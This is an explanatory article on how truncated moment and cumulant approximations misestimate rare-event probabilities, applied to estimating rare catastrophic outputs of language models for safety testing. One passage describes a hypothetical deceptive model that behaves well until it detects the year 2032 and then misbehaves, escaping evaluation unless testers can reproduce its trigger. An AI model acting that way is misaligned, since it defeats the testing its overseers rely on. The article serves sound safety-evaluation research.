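# How truncated moment approximations fail on rare events, and what this means for estimating rare AI failures

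## Moments, cumulants and the problem of a failure too rare to sample

A truncated moment approximation describes a probability distribution by a few summary numbers, usually its mean and variance and sometimes one or two more, and omits or approximates the rest. Statisticians use these methods to correct bell-curve estimates, chemists to model reactions among small numbers of molecules, and epidemiologists and fluid dynamicists to make otherwise endless systems of equations solvable. The methods often describe a system's usual behaviour well but can misestimate the probability of rare behaviour by many orders of magnitude. In the 2020s, AI safety researchers began using them to estimate how likely a neural network is to do something catastrophic, a problem in which only the rare behaviour matters.

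### The estimation problem

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this task low probability estimation. It has three ingredients. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x). An input distribution D fixes how often each input comes up. A detector C looks at the output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The target is the probability

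p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

in the case where p is too small to measure by running the model and counting.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the toy example of an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. Its makers want it never to suggest an action that does large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. "Catastrophic" here describes behaviour that must not happen even once, which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

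The catastrophe detector C must have a reasonable chance of catching each real catastrophe, and some useful model must almost never set it off. Nobody knows how to build such a detector. The Alignment Research Center's default proposal is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. If the weaker system catches a catastrophe only occasionally, the estimate of p will be inaccurate but can still separate a dangerous model from a safe one. If it can never recognise some catastrophes, and the stronger model can identify them, the estimate is worthless. So p is only the probability that C returns 1, and the mathematics below takes C as given.

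Wu and Hilton used a trivial detector so that they could study the rest of the problem. They defined a "catastrophe" as a small language model ranking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to learn the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited the methods under test to 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,000.

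### Why sampling runs out

The obvious method is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N inputs from D, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction that set off the detector. This estimate is right on average however small p is, but its typical error, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). Getting within 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, or a hundred billion runs for a failure with probability one in a billion. When N is far below 1/p, the method almost always returns exactly zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

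A run of zeros does put an upper bound on the failure's probability p. The chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N, and setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 1,500 patients have no reaction, they can rule out a rate above one in 500 at that confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, recommends asking of any report that a drug caused no serious harm how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients were studied for how long. Here, the first question applies to C and the second to N. Clean runs set no lower limit on p, so a million of them are compatible with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and with one of 10⁻⁶⁰.

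Small samples make language models look safer than they are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise could come from errors by the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once in a sample that size, even if every answer were harmless. But it is hard to dispute that larger samples reveal more requests that can get a harmful answer, and none of these requests used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

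### Why such small probabilities matter

One reason is that safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), while deployed models answer billions a day. ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A developer who had seen a million runs without a failure could put the failure rate below 3 in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that bound still allows 7,500 failures daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 7.5 billion runs without a failure, or three days of ChatGPT's entire traffic.

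Safety training in a sense creates the problem of failures too rare to sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes how freshly trained language models often produce undesirable outputs, which later training pushes into the tail of the distribution. These outputs become too rare to see in testing but remain common enough to turn up in use. OpenAI tests models on prompts that resemble real use, but this simulation also loses resolution once an event is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

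The other reason is that the inputs can change. A failure that almost never occurs under D may be common under another distribution, especially one that an attacker chooses. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) calls such shifts the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. He imagines a model that silently checks the year, behaves well before 2032, and does something completely different once 2032 arrives. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. If they instead randomised the names and events, the resulting distribution would contain a convincing forgery, but they would have little hope of drawing it. A method that could measure the tiny probability of the bad behaviour under that distribution would still reveal the change in behaviour.

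That plan depends on D containing inputs close enough to the real trigger. The Alignment Research Center concedes that if a deceptive model misbehaves only on one particular input that the testers cannot produce, an estimate over their distribution will miss the failure.

Importance sampling can make sampling more efficient by drawing inputs that favour the failure and then correcting for the bias, but it still requires finding inputs that fail, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that leads to a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. If the bits are treated as random, it is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. This estimate comes from a description of how the outputs are distributed and requires no example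 of the event. For a neural network, the description has to be short enough to compute, and moments can provide one.

### Moments and cumulants

Let X be a random quantity, for instance a score inside a network when the input is random, and write E for the average. The moment of order k is mₖ = E[Xᵏ]. A cumulant is a combination of moments that isolates what the lower orders do not already explain. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, the first four are:

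| Order | Cumulant in terms of moments | The same, measured from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | κ₁ = m₁ | μ, the mean |
| 2 | κ₂ = m₂ − m₁² | E[(X − μ)²] = σ², the variance |
| 3 | κ₃ = m₃ − 3m₁m₂ + 2m₁³ | E[(X − μ)³] |
| 4 | κ₄ = m₄ − 4m₁m₃ − 3m₂² + 12m₁²m₂ − 6m₁⁴ | E[(X − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴ |

Dividing a cumulant by the matching power of σ removes its units. Skewness, κ₃/σ³, measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and usually positive for one with a long right tail. Excess kurtosis, κ₄/σ⁴, measures how much weight values far from the mean carry compared with a Gaussian (the bell curve) of the same variance. It is zero for a Gaussian and −2 for a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which has no values far from the mean.

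Two or more quantities also have joint moments, such as E[XY]. The corresponding second-order cumulant is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is zero when X and Y are independent.

All the cumulants of X sit inside one function, the cumulant generating function, wherever the average in it is finite around s = 0:

K(s) = log E[e^(sX)] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2! + κ₃s³/3! + …

Taking the logarithm makes cumulants add for independent quantities: the averages of e^(sX) multiply, so their logarithms add, and each cumulant of the sum is the sum of the individual cumulants. Moments above the first do not generally add. Every cumulant of a Gaussian above the second is zero, and apart from a constant, the Gaussian is the only distribution with finitely many nonzero cumulants.

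### Truncating, closing and reading off a tail

Truncating means picking an order K, keeping the cumulants up to that order, and dropping or guessing the rest. With K = 2 and the rest set to zero, this treats X as Gaussian. People set the higher cumulants to zero rather than the higher moments because the moments cannot vanish, since E[X⁴], for example, is never smaller than E[X²] squared. They truncate because the number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have 512 activations (internal numbers) at each layer's output. Describing those to second order takes 512 means and 131,328 variances and covariances. The third order adds 22.5 million numbers and the fourth 2.9 billion. Methods that carry cumulants through a network layer by layer, known as cumulant propagation, therefore have to stop at a low order or find shortcuts.

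Moment closure is a related method for systems that change over time. Suppose a population X starts at an uncertain size and follows dX/dt = X − X². Its mean then obeys dE[X]/dt = E[X] − E[X²], which involves the second moment. The equation for the second moment, dE[X²]/dt = 2E[X²] − 2E[X³], involves the third, and so on. A moment closure cuts this chain by expressing a higher moment in terms of lower ones. For instance, setting the third cumulant, κ₃, to zero gives E[X³] = 3E[X]E[X²] − 2E[X]³, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. Their solution is exact only if κ₃ stays at zero.

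Neither step yet gives the probability of a rare event. That is a tail probability, the chance that X exceeds some threshold far from its typical values, and a few moments don't determine it without an assumption about the distribution's shape. The usual choice is to take the Gaussian with the right mean and variance and calculate its area beyond the threshold. Jones and colleagues tried a version of this on Anthropic's models. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 would be to draw out dangerous chemical or biological information. They gave each query a score, which was a transformed version of its probability. Forecasts from a Gaussian fitted to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores were too low 72% of the time, while forecasts from a line fitted to just the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time. The mean and standard deviation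 mainly describe typical queries, which have little to do with the worst one.

### Absolute and relative error

Whether an approximation is good depends on the measure of error. Suppose the true probability is one in a billion and the estimate is 0. The absolute error is 0.000000001, which would be excellent in almost any other context, but the relative error (the absolute error divided by the true value) is 100%.

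Even relative error is lenient toward underestimates, since none can score worse than 100%, while an estimate 1,000 times too high scores 99,900%. Wu and Hilton use a penalty that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is about 992 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and about 6 for one 1,000 times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is a problem because sampling methods often return zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces it with a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm.

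Truncation is treacherous because the retained moments can be almost exactly right while the estimated probability of a rare event is badly wrong. Suppose X is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, except that with probability one in a billion the draw is replaced by the value 10. The replacement shifts the second moment by about one part in ten million and the fourth by about three parts in a million, but it raises the tenth by 1% and the twentieth more than 150-fold. Someone who keeps only the first four moments would take the distribution for a Gaussian and estimate the probability of a value of 10 or more as 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a hundred trillion times higher. If X were exactly Gaussian, the same approximation would give the right answer. The error therefore depends on whether the dropped terms carry information about the rare event.

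## What a finite list of moments says about a tail

How far to trust a tail estimate depends on how many different distributions fit the moments used to compute it. The moment problem is to determine whether any distribution has a given list of numbers as its moments and, if several do, how much they can differ. *The Chebyshev-Markov Inequalities* (Wang and Haenggi, 2025) traces the tail version to Pafnuty Chebyshev, who asked in 1874 for the sharpest limits that a few moments place on a probability. Andrey Markov worked out these limits in 1884, and they are very wide for rare events.

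### A mean and a variance

If a random quantity X has mean 0 and variance 1, it can reach 5 with any probability from 0 to 1/26. It never reaches 5 if it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If it is 5 with probability 1/26 and −0.2 otherwise, it has the same mean and variance but reaches 5 almost 4% of the time. Choosing between these two distributions with a biased coin leaves the mean and variance unchanged, and varying the bias gives every probability in between. The Gaussian with this mean and variance reaches 5 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 3.5 million draws.

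Nothing above 1/26 is possible, because of Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≥ t) ≤ 1/(1 + t²) for any t > 0.

To prove this, let q(x) = (tx + 1)²/(t² + 1)². Since q is a square, it is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever x ≥ t. The average of q(X) is therefore at least P(X ≥ t). Because q has degree two, its average depends only on the mean and variance of X, and equals (t² + 1)/(t² + 1)² = 1/(1 + t²).

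Bounds from longer lists of moments work the same way, with polynomials of higher degree. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible bound when the fourth moment is also known to be at most κ and the skewness is unknown. For large enough t, this bound is (κ − 1)/((t² − 1)² + κ − 1). If κ is 3, the Gaussian value, the largest possible chance of reaching 5 drops from 1/26 to 1/289, which is still 12,000 times the Gaussian probability. If κ is above 24.04, knowing it doesn't improve the bound at 5, because the distribution that attains 1/26, which takes the values 5 and −0.2, has a fourth moment of 24.04.

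These bounds are tolerable for events that are only a little unusual. The mean and variance alone guarantee a probability of at most 1% only if the threshold is at least 9.95 standard deviations from the mean. Li and colleagues calculate that 3.88 is enough with κ = 3, and a Gaussian needs 2.33. For a probability of one in a billion, the same formulas give 31,600, 211 and 6 standard deviations, respectively.

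### Longer lists

For longer lists of moments, Markov's method builds the distribution that matches the given moments and puts as much probability as possible exactly at the threshold x. This distribution takes only a few values. Gilboa and Peled (2014), in *A differential version of the Chebyshev-Markov-Stieltjes inequalities*, explain that it gives both the largest possible value of P(X ≤ x) and the smallest possible value of P(X < x). The difference between these two values is the probability that the distribution puts at x.

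There is a formula for that probability, which *Analytic properties of distributions associated with multi-state Random Number Generators* (2026) uses to bound distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With 2n moments known, it is

1/(P₀(x)² + P₁(x)² + … + Pₙ(x)²).

Here Pᵢ is a polynomial of degree i. The moments determine its coefficients, because the square of each polynomial must average 1 and the product of any two different ones must average 0. For Gaussian moments, the first three polynomials are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. With two moments known and x = 5, the formula gives 1/(1 + 25) = 1/26, the same as Cantelli's bound.

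At thresholds far from the bulk of the distribution, the worst-case distribution places no probability beyond x, so the formula also gives the largest possible tail probability. The table gives this maximum for distributions whose first few moments exactly match those of a standard Gaussian. The smallest possible tail probability is zero in every row.

| Moments matched | Largest possible P(X ≥ 5) | Largest possible P(X ≥ 10) |
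|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.0032 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The Gaussian itself | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Matching more moments tightens the bound (down each column), but the gap relative to the Gaussian tail grows rapidly as the threshold rises (across each row). A distribution that shares four moments with the Gaussian can reach a threshold of 5 up to 11,000 times as often as the Gaussian does, and a threshold of 10 up to 26 billion billion times as often. The gap grows this way for any fixed number of moments, because the bound falls only as a power of the threshold (x⁻²ⁿ for 2n moments) while the Gaussian tail falls faster than any power.

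*Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* (Lindsay and Basak, 2000) argues that a finite collection of moments reveals very little about the centre of a distribution and defines the tail much more sharply. This is true of absolute differences in probability, but not of ratios. A distribution with the Gaussian's first 20 moments can put 68% of its probability at or below zero, where the Gaussian puts 50%, while its tail probability at 5 can exceed the Gaussian's by at most two in a million. Someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe needs the ratio to be right, and the ratio is much less certain in the tail. 68% is only 1.4 times 50%, whereas the bound at 5 is more than seven times the Gaussian tail probability, and the true value could also be zero.

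### One draw in a billion

The worst cases above are artificial. In the milder example from earlier, the value 10 replaces a standard Gaussian draw one time in a billion. This adds 10⁻⁹ × 10ᵏ to the moment of order k and removes a billionth of the Gaussian moment, which is negligible.

| Order k | Gaussian moment | Added by the replacement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.0003% |
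| 8 | 105 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 945 | 10 | 1% |
| 12 | 10,395 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 14 | 135,135 | 100,000 | 74% |
| 16 | 2,027,025 | 10,000,000 | 490% |

Going from order k to k + 2 multiplies the rare value's added term by 100 but the Gaussian moment by only k + 1. The added term therefore overtakes the Gaussian moment, between orders 14 and 16.

The order one must track depends on how accurately the moments are known. The replacement becomes noticeable at order 12 if each moment is known to within 10%, and at order 16 if each is known to within a factor of two. For exactly known moments, the earlier table shows that agreement with the Gaussian up to order 10 still allows a probability of up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ at 10, while agreement up to order 12 lowers the limit to below one in a billion.

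Rarer or less extreme values show up only in higher moments. If the probability is 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, the crossover moves to between orders 22 and 24. If the probability stays at 10⁻⁹ and the value is 7, the crossover moves to between orders 24 and 26, even though the replacement still makes reaching 7 about 800 times as likely. If the value is 5, the replacement never adds more than 0.02% to any moment. This is harmless because a Gaussian already reaches 5 far more often than once in a billion draws.

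Departures from a Gaussian can be easier to spot in cumulants than in moments, because the Gaussian's higher cumulants are zero. The replacement makes the third cumulant 9.7 × 10⁻⁷. But replacing the Gaussian by the value 2 about once in two million draws gives the same third cumulant without raising the chance of reaching 10, so a small third cumulant doesn't show which change was made.

Sampling cannot supply the missing moments either. The extra 100,000 in the fourteenth moment comes entirely from draws equal to 10, and a million draws have a 0.1% chance of containing one. A sample without such a draw has moments that look Gaussian at every order. High moments are therefore useful here only if someone can calculate them from the mechanism that produces X. Fourteen moments are manageable for one variable, but the 512 activations in one layer of Wu and Hilton's models have about 10²⁷ joint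 moments of order 14 alone.

### Lists that no distribution has

So far every list of moments has belonged to at least one distribution. Truncation can also produce a list that belongs to none. A list is realisable if some distribution has it, and the test rests on the fact that a square can't have a negative average. For any numbers a, b and c, the average of (a + bX + cX²)² must be zero or more. Written out, this average involves the moments up to order four, and requiring it to be non-negative for every a, b and c is the same as requiring the matrix

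| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁ | m₂ |
| m₁ | m₂ | m₃ |
| m₂ | m₃ | m₄ |

to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Longer lists have larger matrices of the same pattern. If the matrices of every size pass, some distribution has the whole infinite list.

With mean 0 and variance 1, the test at order four reduces to m₄ ≥ 1 + m₃². Waiting times for a random event, such as a radioactive decay, follow the exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. Keeping this distribution's first three cumulants and setting the fourth to zero gives m₃ = 2 and m₄ = 3, but the test requires m₄ to be at least 5. With m₄ = 3, the average of (X² − 2X − 1)² would be −2, which is impossible for a square. Closed moment equations can also produce moments that no distribution can have, and then return negative variances in chemistry or negative energies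 in turbulence.

A smaller skewness only delays the failure to a higher order. With a skewness of 1 and all later cumulants set to zero, m₄ = 3 passes the fourth-order test. But the next two moments are m₅ = 10 and m₆ = 25, and the average of (X³ − 6X² + 3X + 5)² would then be −21, which is impossible because a square can't have a negative average.

This failure always occurs, because a cumulant generating function cannot be a polynomial of degree above two. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved this in 1939, as restated in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026). So no distribution has exactly three or four nonzero cumulants, or any other finite number above two. The general proof uses complex analysis, but the cases that matter most for truncation are easy to check.

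If the cumulants stop at the third and the variance is 1, then K(s) = κ₁s + s²/2 + κ₃s³/6. Reweighting the distribution in proportion to e^(sX) gives a distribution with variance K″(s), so K″(s) can't be negative. But K″(s) = 1 + κ₃s, which is negative for s far enough from zero on one side. Stopping at the fourth with κ₄ < 0 fails for the same reason, because K″(s) then contains a negative multiple of s². If κ₄ > 0, the contradiction appears at s = iu, where i is the square root of −1 and u is real. Every value of e^(iuX) has size 1, so its average has size at most 1. The truncated series gives that average a size of exp(−u²/2 + κ₄u⁴/24), which exceeds 1 once u² > 12/κ₄.

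Truncating at the second cumulant gives a Gaussian, but truncating at the third or fourth doesn't give a probability distribution, so there is no tail. The user needs another rule to get a probability from the truncated cumulants.

The theorem puts no limit on how far away the next nonzero cumulant can be. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (Chen, De and Servedio, 2019) gave the first such limit, for variables with variance 1 that stay within a fixed range. After any order ℓ, another cumulant must differ from zero by at least a guaranteed amount, but the order by which it must appear grows exponentially with ℓ, and the guaranteed amount shrinks even faster. So a run of cumulants equal to zero is weak evidence that a distribution is Gaussian.

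The theorem also depends on using ordinary cumulants. Factorial cumulants are a variant suited to counts. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* notes that, for random patterns of points, an expansion in factorial cumulants can stop at an order above two and still describe a valid process if certain constraints hold.

### When all the moments are not enough

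Adding more moments does not always narrow these bounds to a single value, because for some distributions even the infinite list of moments does not determine the tail probability.

The standard example is the lognormal distribution, the distribution of X = e^Z when Z is a standard Gaussian. Its moment of order k is e^(k²/2). Let Y take the values eⁿ, for all integers n, with probability proportional to e^(−n²/2). Its moment of order k is the average of e^(kn). Since kn − n²/2 = k²/2 − (n − k)²/2, the sum of e^(kn) · e^(−n²/2) over n is e^(k²/2) times the sum of e^(−(n−k)²/2). Shifting n by k does not change a sum over all integers, so the second factor cancels when we normalize the probabilities, and the moment is again e^(k²/2). X and Y therefore have the same moment for every whole-number order k, although X is continuous and Y is discrete.

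The lognormal and Y have different tails. One of Y's possible values is e⁵, or about 148.4. The lognormal exceeds 148 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and exceeds 149 with almost the same probability. Y exceeds 148 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ but exceeds 149 with probability only 6.1 × 10⁻⁹. Someone who knew every moment of Y could therefore still use the lognormal to estimate its tail, and get an answer five times too low at 148 and 46 times too high at 149.

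The lognormal's moments grow too fast to determine its distribution. A Gaussian's moments grow slowly enough that no other distribution shares them all. Since ln X is Gaussian when X is lognormal, the moments of ln X would determine the distribution of X, even though the moments of X do not.

Moments that don't determine a distribution can still limit its tail. *Probability distributions for quantum stress tensors in four dimensions* (2012) studies random fluctuations in quantities such as the energy density of a quantum field. The moments of these fluctuations grow roughly like (3n − 4)!, fast enough that many distributions may share them, but they still rule out a tail that falls much more slowly than the one the paper fitted.

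A variable confined to a finite range doesn't have this problem, because its full list of moments always determines its distribution. But it can take many moments to get close. For a variable between −1 and 1 with bounded density, Gilboa and Peled give an upper limit on the gap between the extremes after n moments. This limit shrinks like 1/n in the middle of the range and 1/n² at the ends. Ignoring constants, it reaches one in a billion at the ends only after about 30,000 moments, though the gap may shrink faster for particular distributions.

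### Filling in the rest with maximum entropy

In practice people want a single distribution, so they need a rule for choosing one from all those that fit. A popular choice is maximum entropy, which picks the distribution that is most spread out, as measured by the average of −ln f(X), where f is the density. If the known moments run up to order K and a maximum exists, its density has the form

f(x) = exp(−λ₀ − λ₁x − … − λ_K x^K),

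with the λ's chosen to match the moments. For a positive variable with a known mean, this is the exponential distribution. For a known mean and variance, it is the Gaussian.

In *Model Reconstruction for Moment-based Stochastic Chemical Kinetics* (2014), Andreychenko, Mikeev and Wolf used the rule to turn approximate moments of molecule counts back into probabilities. They found the results surprisingly close to a nearly exact numerical solution for three small reaction networks, two of which had distributions with several peaks. They describe the result as the least biased estimate that fits the moments, one that "makes no assumptions about the missing information".

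That description is misleading for a tail, because the formula for f fixes how the far tail behaves. With two moments, the tail falls like e^(−cx²) for some constant c, and with four it falls like e^(−cx⁴), unless λ₄ is zero. The shape changes because the user kept more moments, even if the system is the same. For the distribution that takes the values 5 and −0.2, maximum entropy with two moments gives the Gaussian, which puts the chance of reaching 5 at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, although the true chance is 1 in 26.

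Adding two more moments doesn't fix the estimate in the one-in-a-billion example either. The fourth cumulant is 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, which could come from a value of 10 with probability 10⁻⁹, a value of 100 with probability of about 10⁻¹³, or an even larger and rarer value. Distributions with larger, rarer values stay closer to the Gaussian, so they have higher entropy. Solving for the λ's gives a density that is almost exactly Gaussian, plus a second bump near 6 million with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. The estimated chance of reaching 10 is still 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

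Only the tiny skewness keeps the bump from moving further out. If the rare value were +10 or −10 with equal probability, the skewness would be zero, and pushing the bumps outward would always raise the entropy a little more, so no maximum-entropy distribution with those four moments would exist.

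## Why Edgeworth and Gram–Charlier corrections break down in the tail

Maximum entropy is one way to turn a few cumulants into a tail probability. The older Edgeworth and Gram–Charlier methods start from a Gaussian and add a correction for each further cumulant. They suit sums of many independent terms because, by the central limit theorem, such a sum, suitably rescaled, approaches a Gaussian as the number of terms grows. The higher cumulants of the rescaled sum are then small, so this should be the best case for truncation. Even here, the corrections fail in the tail, although they work well near the centre.

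### Deriving the corrections

Take n independent terms with the same distribution. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of one term, g₃ its skewness and g₄ its excess kurtosis. The standardised sum is

S = (X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ)/(σ√n).

Cumulants of independent terms add, and dividing a variable by σ√n divides its cumulant of order r by (σ√n)ʳ. So S has mean 0, variance 1, skewness g₃/√n and excess kurtosis g₄/n, and each further cumulant brings another factor of 1/√n. The cumulant generating function of S is s²/2 + g₃s³/(6√n) + g₄s⁴/(24n) + …. Taking its exponential and sorting the terms by powers of n gives

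E[e^(sS)] = e^(s²/2) · [1 + g₃s³/(6√n) + (g₄s⁴/24 + g₃²s⁶/72)/n + …].

The s⁶ term comes from squaring the skewness term.

The next step is to turn this back into probabilities. The factor e^(s²/2) corresponds to the standard Gaussian density φ(x), and sᵏe^(s²/2) corresponds to φ(x) multiplied by a polynomial of degree k, the Hermite polynomial Heₖ(x). (The same polynomials are useful for expanding the activation functions of neural networks.) The ones needed here are He₂ = x² − 1, He₃ = x³ − 3x and He₅ = x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x. Integrating the density from x upwards lowers each index by one, and the result is the Edgeworth expansion:

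P(S ≥ x) = 1 − Φ(x) + φ(x) · [g₃He₂(x)/(6√n) + (g₄He₃(x)/24 + g₃²He₅(x)/72)/n + …].

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x.

### Ten waiting times

Suppose each term is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, so g₃ = 2 and g₄ = 6. The total of ten waits has mean 10 and standard deviation √10 ≈ 3.16, and its exact distribution is easy to compute. The table gives the probability that the total lies at least the stated number of standard deviations above or below its mean.

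| Estimate | 1 above | 5 above | 8 above | 3 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.155 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gaussian | 0.159 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| With skewness | 0.159 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| With the fourth cumulant too | 0.155 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

One standard deviation out, the four-cumulant estimate is within 0.5% of the true value. At five, the Gaussian estimate is 450 times too low, and adding the two corrections in turn reduces that factor to 32 and then 5. At eight, the corrected estimate is 170,000 times too low. Every estimate below the first row is the Gaussian tail plus φ(x) times a polynomial, so it eventually falls like e^(−x²/2). The true tail falls far more slowly, roughly like e^(−3.16x), and no polynomial can make up the difference far enough into the tail.

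In the lower tail, the skewness correction gives a negative probability. Adding the fourth-cumulant correction makes the estimate positive again, but 230,000 times too high. Waiting times can't be negative, so their sum can't fall more than 3.16 standard deviations below its mean, but the formula doesn't account for this limit.

### Gram–Charlier, and why more terms may not help

The Gram–Charlier series contains the same terms in a different order. It expresses the density as φ(x) times a sum of Hermite polynomials. The coefficient of Heₖ(x) is the average of Heₖ(S) divided by k!, and the sum is cut off at some k. Stopping at k = 4 keeps the terms with g₃ and g₄ but drops the g₃² term, which is of order 1/n like the g₄ term. For the ten waiting times, dropping it lowers the estimate at five standard deviations from 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶.

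The Gram–Charlier series also converges only for densities that fall faster than e^(−x²/4), as Blinnikov and Moessner (1997) explain in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions*. Distributions with exponential tails, such as the waiting times, fall too slowly. Blinnikov and Moessner tried the series with 2, 6, 12 and 36 terms on a sum of five squared Gaussians, and it became less accurate as they added terms.

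They recommend Edgeworth's ordering, but it doesn't generally converge either. It is an asymptotic series. For a fixed number of terms, the error shrinks as n grows, but for a fixed n, adding terms eventually increases the error. *Near-Gaussian distributions for modelling discrete stellar velocity data with heteroskedastic uncertainties* (2020) wrongly describes the Edgeworth expansion as designed to converge for any density. For a sum of n exponential variables, the series diverges because the exact density contains the gamma function of n, whose expansion in powers of 1/n (Stirling's series) diverges for every n.

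Divergence may not be apparent in the first several terms. With five, six, seven and eight cumulants, the Edgeworth estimates at five standard deviations are 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the last is only 13% too low. At eight standard deviations, the eight-cumulant estimate is still 21 times too low. Edgeworth's ordering of the terms is also not always better than Gram–Charlier's. *Analytical and numerical expressions for the number of atomic configurations* (2020) used both series to count the ways of arranging electrons in a group of atomic shells. Edgeworth did best with four corrections and then got worse, while Gram–Charlier was more accurate and diverged only beyond order 56.

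### A guarantee about the wrong error

Under mild conditions, the absolute error of the Edgeworth expansion after K cumulants is at most a constant divided by n^((K−1)/2), and the same bound holds at every x. In the tail, however, a small absolute error can be a large relative error. At five standard deviations, the four-cumulant estimate for the waiting times is off by only 0.0001, but the relative error is fivefold. Even for a sum of a million terms, the four-cumulant bound is about 10⁻⁹ times the constant, so it barely constrains the estimate for an event whose probability is one in a billion.

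Blinnikov and Moessner suggest using the size of the last term as a rough measure of the error. This measure would have indicated a large error here, because at five standard deviations each of the first three corrections is larger than the estimate it corrects.

### How far out each order holds

The mathematician Harald Cramér encountered this problem in insurance. A company that adds up n claims needs to know the chance of a ruinous total, and knowing that the total is approximately Gaussian isn't enough. His 1938 paper, translated as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018), studies the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one. He first noted that the bound on the Gaussian approximation's absolute error proves that this ratio approaches 1 only out to about ½√(log n) standard deviations, which is less than 2 for a million claims.

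Cramér assumed that the average of e^(sX) is finite for s near zero. He then proved that, for x above 1 and well short of √n,

P(S ≥ x)/(1 − Φ(x)) ≈ exp[c₀x³/√n + c₁x⁴/n + c₂x⁵/n^(3/2) + …],

where c₀ = g₃/6, c₁ = (g₄ − 3g₃²)/24, and each later coefficient brings in one more cumulant. The Gaussian drops the entire exponent, so it is accurate only while x³/√n is small, or x is well below n^(1/6). Beyond that, if the skewness isn't zero, the ratio goes to infinity or to zero, depending on the sign of the skewness.

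Someone who knows K cumulants can keep the exponent up to the term with c at index K − 3. The first missing term is of order x^(K+1)/n^((K−1)/2), which is small while x is well below

n^((K−1)/(2(K+1))).

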